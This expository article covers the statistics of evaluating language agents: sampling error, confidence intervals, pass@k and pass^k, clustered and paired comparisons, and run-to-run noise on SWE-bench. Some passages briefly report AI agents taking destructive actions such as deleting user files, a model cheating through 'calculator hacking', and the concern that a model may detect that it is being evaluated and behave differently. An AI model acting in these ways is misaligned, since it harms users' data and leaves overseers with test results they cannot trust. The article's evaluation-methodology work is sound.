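# Exact, variance-reduced and sampled evaluation of language agents

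## What an agent's benchmark score estimates

A language agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file, to complete a task that a person has set. Developers and outside evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. They usually let the agent attempt every task once or a few times, then report the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Safety benchmarks work in much the same way but report how often the agent did something harmful.

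An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because the model draws its words from a probability distribution and because websites, servers and simulated users vary. A published score is one outcome of this random process, so a reader needs to know which fixed number the score estimates and how far the score is likely to be from that number.

### The agent and its loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the program around the model that writes the prompts, carries out the model's requests to use tools, records what has happened and stops the work when a limit is reached. At each step the model receives an observation, such as a list of the files in a folder, and produces an action, such as a command to delete one of them. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then changes and returns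 a new observation. The loop continues until the agent finishes, gives up or runs out of steps. An episode is one attempt at one task, from start to end. A benchmark run consists of one episode for every task in the benchmark.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an episode a "trial" and separates its transcript from its outcome. An agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

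Here, "agent" means the model and its scaffold together, since a score always comes from the pair. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, also counts the tools, the stopping rule, the grader and the resource budget as part of what a leaderboard row describes. Supporting a claim about the model alone would require testing each model with several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models. The choice of scaffold can matter for safety. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work in a user's workspace, Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest rate of unsafe execution under all four scaffolds, but its rate ranged from 58.02% to 63.88% depending on the scaffold. The benchmark's 328 cases come from only 76 source tasks, so chance may explain part of the gap.

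### States, actions and policies

Researchers usually describe the loop as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, apply it to language agents. Its parts are:

- a set of states *s*, which for a web agent include the contents of the current page and the output of its tools, with a probability for each possible starting state;
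- a set of actions *a*, such as clicking a button, calling a tool or writing a reply;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′;
- a reward, the number that each step earns, which in most benchmarks is 0 until the end and then 1 for success;
- a horizon H, the largest number of actions in an episode.

"Markov" means that each transition depends only on the present state and action.

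The agent enters this description as a policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward:

V(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(H−1)]

where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and E is the average over everything random, in the agent and in the environment. Many textbook versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which matters for tasks that never end and is unnecessary when episodes have a limited length. With a reward of 1 for success, the value is the probability of success. With a reward of 1 for an episode that contains a defined unsafe event, the same formula gives the harm probability. One policy therefore has many values, one for each thing an evaluator decides to count.

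Most agents choose their next action based on the whole transcript, not only on the computer's current state. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the episode. Two episodes could end with identical files, one with such an edit and one without, and the agent's action probabilities would differ. If a description treated these as the same state, no single policy could give the agent's action probabilities in both episodes.

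Treating the history as the state restores the Markov condition. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) starts with an environment whose true state the agent sees only in part. It defines the history hₜ at step *t* as the sequence of all observations, actions and rewards so far, and the policy as a rule π(aₜ | hₜ) from histories to action probabilities. The Markov condition holds because the next history is the old one with an action and its result added, and the old history contains everything on which the agent could base its choice. If a scaffold cuts or summarises old text, the policy depends only on what remains, but the environment can still depend on actions no longer in the text, such as the deletion of a file.

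This choice of state makes the number of states very large. An agent with ten possible actions, each with ten possible results, has 100 possible histories after one step and ten billion after five.

### The file-deletion example

An invented example illustrates these definitions. An agent is told to delete a folder, and its first action can be either to delete it immediately or to check for a backup. If it deletes immediately, there is a 20% chance that it destroys the only copy of the contents, which counts as a harm, and an 80% chance that a copy survives and the task succeeds. If it checks first, there is a 90% chance that it then deletes the folder safely, which counts as a success, and a 10% chance that it gives up, which counts as neither a success nor a harm.

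Two agents face this task. Agent A checks first with probability 0.90 and agent B with probability 0.95, and they behave alike after the check. The 20% is a transition probability of the environment, while the other numbers are part of the agents' policies. Checking does not change the folder, so only the history distinguishes an agent that has checked from one that has not.

Every episode follows one of four paths, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it.

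| Path | Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then delete safely | Success | 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.810 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 |
| Check, then give up | Neither | 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.090 | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 |
| Delete at once, a copy survives | Success | 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.080 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.040 |
| Delete at once, only copy destroyed | Harm | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020 | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010 |

Agent A succeeds with probability 0.810 + 0.080 = 0.890 and does harm with probability 0.02. Agent B succeeds with probability 0.895 and does harm with probability 0.01. B does harm half as often as A, but its success rate is only half a percentage point higher because its extra caution also makes it give up slightly more often. A benchmark that counts only successes would therefore give the two agents nearly the same score.

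Accidents of this type happen. OpenAI's system card warns that following an instruction as plain as "clean the folder" can involve running a command that destroys data. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. The files were later restored from a copy that survived in Dropbox, an online storage service.

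With a harm probability of 2% per episode, agent A would have about an 87% chance of destroying at least one folder if it handled 100 such requests independently. For B, the chance would be about 63%. For agents that configure computer networks, *ANI-Gamut* (2026) puts the acceptable probability of damage to existing services at about one in 100,000, a standard taken from telephone and data carriers. Agent A's rate is 2,000 times that. The benchmark scores each run as damaged or undamaged, however much broke, and the example uses the same yes-or-no definition of harm.

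### The quantity and the estimate

Agent A's success probability of 0.89 is a fixed number. An evaluator who runs A for twenty episodes and sees seventeen successes has a different number, 0.85, and would probably get another one tomorrow. Statisticians call the fixed number the estimand and the calculated one the estimate. With θ for the estimand and θ̂ for the estimate, three definitions describe the error over imagined repetitions of the whole measurement:

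bias = E[θ̂] − θ

variance = E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²]

standard error = √variance

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average, and the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, expresses that scatter in the units of the score. The expected squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, so an evaluator may sensibly accept a little bias if doing so greatly reduces the variance.

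A single episode of agent A scores 1 with probability 0.89 and 0 otherwise. The score's expected value is 0.89, so it is unbiased, but its standard error of about 0.31 makes it nearly useless as a measurement. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate the tools and skills they give to agents, also describes a single run per task as unbiased but very imprecise. Averaging over more episodes reduces the standard error.

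Running more episodes does not reduce bias. Suppose that a grader wrongly passes one unsuccessful episode in twenty. Agent A's expected score rises from 0.89 to 0.8955, and the average over a million episodes would be close to the wrong figure. The bias of 0.0055 exceeds the true gap between A and B. If the same grader marks both agents, most of the bias cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, unless the grader is more lenient with one agent's style of work. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded web-agent episodes, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts graded the episodes, but GPT-4o ranked first when the model GPT-4o-mini graded them.

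An estimate is easiest to mistake for the true value when the estimate is zero. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a search for harmless-looking instructions that lead computer-using agents into unsafe acts. To check that the original tasks were safe, the researchers ran each one five times, kept those with no unsafe episode, and reported a 0% baseline harm rate for them. Agent A would pass that test about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and an agent that did harm in one episode out of five would still pass it about a third of the time. The check is worth making, but it shows only that harm is not very frequent.

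### Three quantities behind one score

A precise score can still mislead readers who mistake what it estimates. Readers could interpret a figure such as "79% on a benchmark of 500 tasks" in at least three ways.

The narrowest quantity a benchmark score can estimate is the agent's average success probability on the benchmark's own tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 software problems from public Python projects. An agent has its own success probability pᵢ on each task *i*, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, and the quantity is the average, (p₁ + … + p₅₀₀)/500. Because the tasks are fixed, the only uncertainty comes from the randomness of the episodes, and enough repetitions would remove it. In Huang's data, two leading entries scored 0.792 and 0.788, or 396 tasks solved against 394. The first entry solved two more tasks in those particular episodes, but this doesn't establish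 that its average pᵢ is higher.

Most readers care about the average success probability over the wider population of tasks from which the 500 were sampled. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards institute, calls this average generalized accuracy and the average over the fixed tasks benchmark accuracy. Generalized accuracy has wider error margins because a different sample of tasks would have given a different average, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed tasks but not on the population. Rerunning the same tasks does not remove the error from sampling tasks. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses a model in which the benchmark randomly draws a difficulty for each prompt and the language model then randomly draws an answer.

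The population also needs to be defined. SWE-bench's problems come from several code repositories in unequal numbers, and Huang shows that giving each repository equal weight changes what the score estimates, even when the episodes stay the same. The way repeated attempts are counted also changes what the score estimates. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds raises scores by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points compared with counting a single attempt. Zhang borrows a rule from clinical trials, where researchers must state the population, the treatment, the outcome, the summary measure and how they handle events that interrupt the treatment. For agents, such events include a crashed server or an exhausted budget.

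The probability of harm in use is even further from what the benchmark measures. It concerns unsafe events rather than successes, and whatever real users ask for in real environments rather than the benchmark's tasks. If the only copy is at stake in 2% of users' folders instead of 20%, agent A's harm probability falls from 2% to 0.2% without any change in the agent. The agent's policy can also differ between test and use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) raises the concern that a model may recognise an evaluation and act on that knowledge, which would make its test behaviour an unreliable guide to its behaviour in deployment. If the only copy is at stake in 20% of folders in both settings, an agent that checked for backups 90% of the time under test and 60% of the time elsewhere would show 2% harm on the benchmark and 8% in use.

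Developers know that their test sets do not measure how often a model misbehaves in use. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it built its disallowed-content tests from difficult cases, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the rates in use directly. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. Among behaviours whose real frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change in 92% of comparable cases, against 54% for a test set of difficult prompts.

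The frequencies were harder to predict. For one form of cheating, which the researchers call calculator hacking, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including their tools (the transitions, in a decision process), and much less to changes in what users asked (the starting states). OpenAI has since applied the approach to agents. In September 2026 it reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier model Sol. This ratio is probably more reliable than either rate alone, because a simulation error that scales both rates equally cancels out.

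### Ways to learn the numbers

An evaluator without the table for agents A and B could find its contents in several ways. The common one is sampled evaluation, which means running many episodes and averaging the results. The evaluator can also compute the values exactly, by multiplying and adding as the table does, if the environment is finite, its states and actions are fully listed, and the transition probabilities and the agents' action probabilities are known. A procedure called backward induction keeps this manageable in larger cases. An evaluator who has recorded episodes only from agent A can reweight them to estimate B's values, counting each immediate deletion half as much because B chooses it with probability 0.05 and A with probability 0.10. When there are too many paths to list, examining some of them can still give a guarantee. If the evaluator establishes that A checks first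 with probability 0.90 and that no harm follows a check, A's harm probability cannot exceed 10%, whatever happens on the remaining paths.

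## Sampling error in scores from repeated episodes

An evaluator who estimates a probability by running episodes and counting successes can also calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be. The statistical methods are old, but evaluators of language models have applied them unevenly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) collects the basic advice, which is to report a standard error with every score, correct it when tasks come in related groups, compare models task by task, and calculate beforehand how many tasks a comparison needs. Later papers have mostly refined the advice on which sources of randomness the standard error should include.

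### The standard error of a success rate

Let X be 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, with success probability p. Both 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so E[X²] = E[X] = p and

Var(X) = E[X²] − (E[X])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent episodes add up, so the number of successes in n episodes has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves

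standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For agent A in the file-deletion example, with p = 0.89, twenty episodes give a standard error of 0.07, so a result of 17 successes, or 0.85, is not unusual. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. The evaluator does not know p and uses the observed rate instead.

This substitution works poorly when there are few episodes. Evaluators usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The common method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, since the average of many independent results has a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For 17 successes in 20 episodes, it gives 0.69 to 1.01, but a success rate can't exceed 1. For 20 successes in 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 1, even though 20 successes don't prove that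 the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small benchmarks and found that 95% intervals from this method contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell short.

The Wilson interval avoids both failures. It contains every value of p that satisfies

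|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from the candidate value p rather than the observed rate, so the standard error is not zero when every episode succeeds. For 17 successes in 20 episodes, the 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 0.95, and for 0 harmful episodes in 20, it runs from 0 to 0.16. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is wider (0.62 to 0.97 for the 17 successes). For a safety claim, that guarantee may be worth the extra width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating all values of p as equally likely and, after s successes and f failures, takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution.

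### Variation between tasks and within them

Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a large, unseen population of tasks, over which the agent's success probabilities pᵢ average to p. One episode on one randomly chosen task still succeeds with probability p, and its variance is still p(1 − p). The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

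Expanding the right-hand side confirms it, because the first term equals E[pᵢ²] − p² and the second equals p − E[pᵢ²]. The first term measures how much tasks differ in difficulty. The second is the agent's own randomness on a given task, averaged over tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. With N tasks and m episodes on each, the variance of the overall score is

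Var(score) = Var(pᵢ)/N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(Nm)

Running more episodes per task reduces only the second term, which comes from variation between episodes of the same task. Adding more tasks reduces both that term and the first, which comes from variation between tasks. The first term is zero when the score is meant to estimate the average over only the benchmark's own tasks.

In the file-deletion example, suppose the 20% chance of destroying the only copy arises because one folder in five has no other copy. Agent A's harm probability is then 0.10 in those folders and 0 in the rest. The variance between folders is 0.0016 and the average variance within them is 0.018, for a total of 0.0196, or 0.02 × 0.98. With one episode in each of 100 folders, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points on a harm rate of 2%. Ten episodes in each folder reduce it to 0.58 points, but more repeats in the same 100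 folders cannot reduce it below 0.40 points. Running the same total of 1,000 episodes in 1,000 folders, one per folder, gives a standard error of 0.44 points.

For a fixed number of episodes, new tasks therefore always reduce the variance at least as much as repeats do. But the evaluator may have no new tasks, since good specialised ones are expensive to write. Miller calculates that if the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds.

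Separating the two parts requires at least two episodes per task. The observed success rates vary more than the true pᵢ because each contains sampling noise, so the evaluator has to subtract an estimate of the variance this noise adds. Wang tested this on comparisons of two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without the correction, the estimated variance between problems had an error of about 70%, even when the simulated sample grew to 2,000 problems.

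A cruder method is to run the whole benchmark a few times and take the standard deviation of the final scores. This measures only the agent's randomness, not the variation from the choice of tasks. It also gives a noisier estimate of that randomness than the same data allow. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimated from the five final scores was about 500 times as variable as the one estimated from the individual answers.

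Evaluators can also make the agent less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Miller advises against this unless the agent will run at that temperature in use. In a true/false test where the pᵢ are evenly spread, a temperature of zero turns every pᵢ above one half into 1 and the rest into 0. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats no longer reduce the score's variance. Where possible, it is better to remove the randomness by reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model. Miller recommends this for questions that the model answers in one token (a word or piece of a word), but an agent's success usually depends on thousands of tokens and on the environment's responses.

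### Success in any attempt and success in every attempt

The average of the pᵢ is also known as pass@1, the probability of success in a single attempt. Two other scores describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

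Pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can identify a successful attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time. Agent A's pass@4 on the file-deletion task is 0.9999, while its pass^4 is 0.63.

An evaluator who has run m episodes per task and seen cᵢ successes on task i can estimate both without bias:

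pass@k ≈ average of 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ average of C(cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is 0 when b is larger than a. The second fraction is the share of possible groups of k episodes that contain only successes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study of how much agents' scores vary between runs, points out that both formulas reduce to the ordinary success rate when k = 1.

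Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives too high an estimate on average, because it counts the same lucky episode several times. The unbiased formula, however, gives an estimated pass^20 of 0 for an agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 episodes, whereas the simpler calculation gives 0.36. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, uses the biased formula because the unbiased one cannot distinguish between models on hard tasks with few successes.

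In both cases the evaluator has to calculate the score for each task first and then average the scores. For two tasks with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, pass^4 is 0.36, but applying the formula to the average probability of 0.7 gives 0.24.

Scores for repeated success are also noisier than the plain success rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the exact variance of both estimators. For agent A with twenty episodes, their formula gives a standard error of 0.20 for pass^4, nearly three times the 0.07 for pass@1.

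The choice of score can change the apparent result of a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Training raised pass@1 in all five business scenarios, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. Training probably made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

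### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent draws. Many benchmarks contain groups, or clusters, of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one code repository. An agent that fails one is likely to fail the others, so each adds less information than an unrelated task would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

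clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on task i, s̄ is the average score over all n tasks, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks in the same cluster. If tasks in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about 10%. *AgentS4D* has 328 cases from 76 source tasks. Its correct standard error would be about twice the ordinary one if every source had the same number of cases and cases from the same source always had the same result.

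Repeated episodes on the same task also form a cluster, and treating them as independent is probably the easiest mistake to make with agents. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Assuming that all 400 attempts were independent gave a standard error of 0.025 for the population average, while the correct calculation gave 0.073. With 100 attempts per task, the incorrect standard error would fall to about 0.011, although the evaluator would still have seen only 20 tasks.

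Rewording a question does not create a new task either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether later training has made a model less safe. Two of its three question sets contain 30 questions in six wordings each, and the analysis counts them as 30 independent units rather than 180. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals based on the normal approximation were also too narrow for very small benchmarks.

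### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Most evaluators want to know whether one agent is better than another. If the agents attempt separate samples of tasks, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. If both attempt the same N tasks once, a covariance term reduces it:

Var(difference) = [Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(p_Aᵢ, p_Bᵢ)]/N

Here s_A and s_B are the agents' scores on a random task, and p_Aᵢ and p_Bᵢ are their success probabilities on task i. The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard for both agents. A selection of unusually hard tasks then lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. The agents' own randomness does not cancel, because A's luck in an episode is independent of B's. In Miller's example, where the success probabilities are known exactly and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes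 a third of the variance. Pairing requires no extra episodes, only a record of the result on each task.

Repeats are worthwhile in a paired comparison when much of the variation left after pairing comes from the models' own randomness. Wang measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the randomness usually exceeded the remaining variation between tasks, so pairing and repeats work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that scores about 50% needs a lead of roughly 11 points for significance at the 5% level without either method. Pairing or averaging over repeats alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The earlier point that repeats soon stop helping therefore applies to a single agent's score on a population of tasks, but repeats can still make a paired comparison much more precise.

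Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one attempt per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. The rule assumes that the pᵢ have a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most tasks are either nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Each model's own randomness then accounts for exactly half of its variance, p(1 − p). If two models find the same tasks equally hard, the variation between tasks cancels and the two halves add up to p(1 − p), the variance for one model. For a score of 79% on 500 tasks, the rule gives a standard error of 1.8 points.

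Wang's data are all about whether answers are correct, so the rule may not hold for harm rates. In the file-deletion example, the rule would understate the standard error of the difference in harm by about a sixth.

When each agent has attempted every task once, only the tasks on which their results differ help to separate them. If A alone solved W_A tasks and B alone solved W_B, the sign test calculates

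z = (W_A − W_B)/√(W_A + W_B)

and calls the difference significant at the 5% level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The two leading SWE-bench Verified entries in Huang's data solved 396 and 394 tasks. The agents must have differed on at least two tasks, so z cannot exceed 2/√2, or 1.41. No pattern of results on the individual tasks could make that lead significant.

The normal approximation fails here too when there are few disagreements, and the exact version of McNemar's test should replace it. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for such comparisons, switches to the exact test below 25 disagreements. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, since a ranking of nine models implies 36 pairs and some will differ by chance. When the library was applied to published scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not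 significant.

### Judges, prompts and scaffolds

Standard errors usually describe an evaluation with one grader and one set of instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats these as further sources of variance. In simplified form, leaving out interactions between the sources,

Var(score) = σ²_task/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/J

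where V is the number of prompt wordings, J is the number of models used as judges and each σ² is the variance from that source. Adding tasks reduces only the first term. With one judge and one prompt, a larger benchmark therefore produces a narrower interval around a number that depends on that judge and that prompt.

Messing tested this on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of model answers. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had roughly the intended 95% coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000. Messing first reported that ordinary standard errors were 40 to 60% smaller than the correct ones across several applications. A later revision gives 53 to 70% for the applications to safety and political ideology.

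These percentages depend on how subjective the grading is, so they can't serve as a general correction factor. On 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, judge choice accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Thinkingbox has no judge variance of this kind because its grader compares the final database state with the required one.

The purpose of the measurement also matters. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the judge, which is compatible with Messing's finding. Kaplan uses the same judge to compare a model before and after a change, so the judge's bias largely cancels. Messing asks how far an absolute rate would move with different judges.

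The scaffold can affect an agent's scores in a similar way to the prompt. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard are calculated only from reruns of those tasks. These intervals separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published intervals are reasonable for those 89 tasks with the scaffold used, but not for command-line work in general.

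### How many episodes a comparison needs

A comparison can fail to detect a real difference simply because it is too small. The chance of detecting a difference of a given size is the test's power, and evaluators conventionally aim for 80%. A test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, so δ has to equal 2.80 standard errors. For independent episodes of two agents, solving for n gives

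n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/δ²

where n is the number of episodes for each agent. Agents A and B do harm with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01, so the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099)/0.01², or about 2,300 episodes per agent. Their success probabilities are 0.89 and 0.895, and telling these apart takes 7.85 × (0.0979 + 0.0940)/0.005², or about 60,000 episodes per agent. The harm comparison needs 26 times fewer episodes because the gap is twice as large and rare events have a smaller variance.

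Miller's general formula allows for pairing and for m episodes per task:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/m + σ²_B/m)/δ²

Now n is the number of tasks, ω² is the variance of p_Aᵢ − p_Bᵢ between tasks, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances within tasks. With ω² = 1/9 and no randomness within tasks, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 tasks. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

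If one folder in five has no other copy, ω² for harm is only 0.0004, while σ²_A and σ²_B add up to 0.0275. Nearly all the noise therefore comes from the agents' own choices, so giving both agents the same folders only reduces the number of folders needed from about 2,300 to 2,200. Running ten episodes in each folder reduces that number to about 250, but takes roughly 2,500 episodes per agent.

Many agent benchmarks have 500 tasks or fewer. With 500 independent episodes per agent, an evaluator would have about a 25% chance of detecting that B does harm half as often as A. The chance of detecting the half-point difference in success would be about 6%, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate.

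## How much of the reported difference between agents is noise

The formulas for sampling error require an estimate of how much an agent's results vary when the agent and tasks stay the same, which a single benchmark run can't provide. Several groups measured this variation in 2026 by running the same agents repeatedly. Their results can be used to judge whether published differences in success and safety are larger than this variation.

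### Ten runs of the same agent

The largest of these experiments is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by three researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for programming; and Devstral-2, a larger programming model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, a minimal one they wrote themselves, called nano-agent, and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Each of these six agents attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 episodes.

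The table gives the average score over ten runs, in percent, followed by the standard deviation of the ten scores.

| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
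| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The median standard deviation is about 1.5 points. At temperature 0, only three of the six configurations have standard deviations above 1.5 points, although the paper's abstract says that the deviations exceed 1.5 points even at that setting. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. These ranges are less informative than the standard deviations because a range grows with the number of runs. For ten normally distributed scores, the range averages about three standard deviations.

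When single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. A lead based on one run of each agent has to exceed about 4.2 points to be significant at the 5% level, even if the claim concerns only those 500 tasks. A developer who ran an agent ten times and published only the best score would gain about 2.3 points on average from luck alone.

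The researchers put the same deviation into the standard power formula. Each agent needs about 9 runs, or 4,500 episodes, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs, or 18,000 episodes, while a 5-point difference takes two runs. At the largest deviation in the table, 1.8 points, detecting a 1-point difference would take 51 runs.

These three models are well behind the best current agents, whose scores may be steadier. The paper cites another group that found a median deviation of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

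### The agent's share of the variance

Every run used the same tasks, so the variation between runs comes only from the agent and its environment. The variance of a run's score is therefore E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/500, where pᵢ is the agent's success probability on task *i*. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym scored 34.4% with a deviation of 1.5 points, which gives

E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125

The total variance of a single episode on a random task is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.2257. About half comes from the agent's randomness, and the other half from some tasks being harder than others.

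The same calculation for all twelve configurations gives shares from 18% to 93%. That spread is mostly noise, because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is accurate only to within about a quarter of its value. Adding up the variances across the twelve configurations gives a share of 49%, which agrees with the even split assumed in Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons.

If the split also holds for stronger agents, an agent that scores 79% on 500 tasks has a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The researchers expect longer tasks to increase the variation, but the standard deviation on 500 independent tasks cannot exceed 2.2 points, because the variance of a pass-or-fail episode is at most 0.25.

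Scores for repeated attempts show how much luck matters on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The paper suggests that better agents are more consistent. However, Devstral-2 also had the largest gain from one attempt to five, 24.9 points, when run in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, so consistency seems to depend on the combination of model and scaffold.

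### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

A language model scores every possible next token, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the token with the highest score. The same input can still produce different text, because the scores are sums of many rounded numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101.

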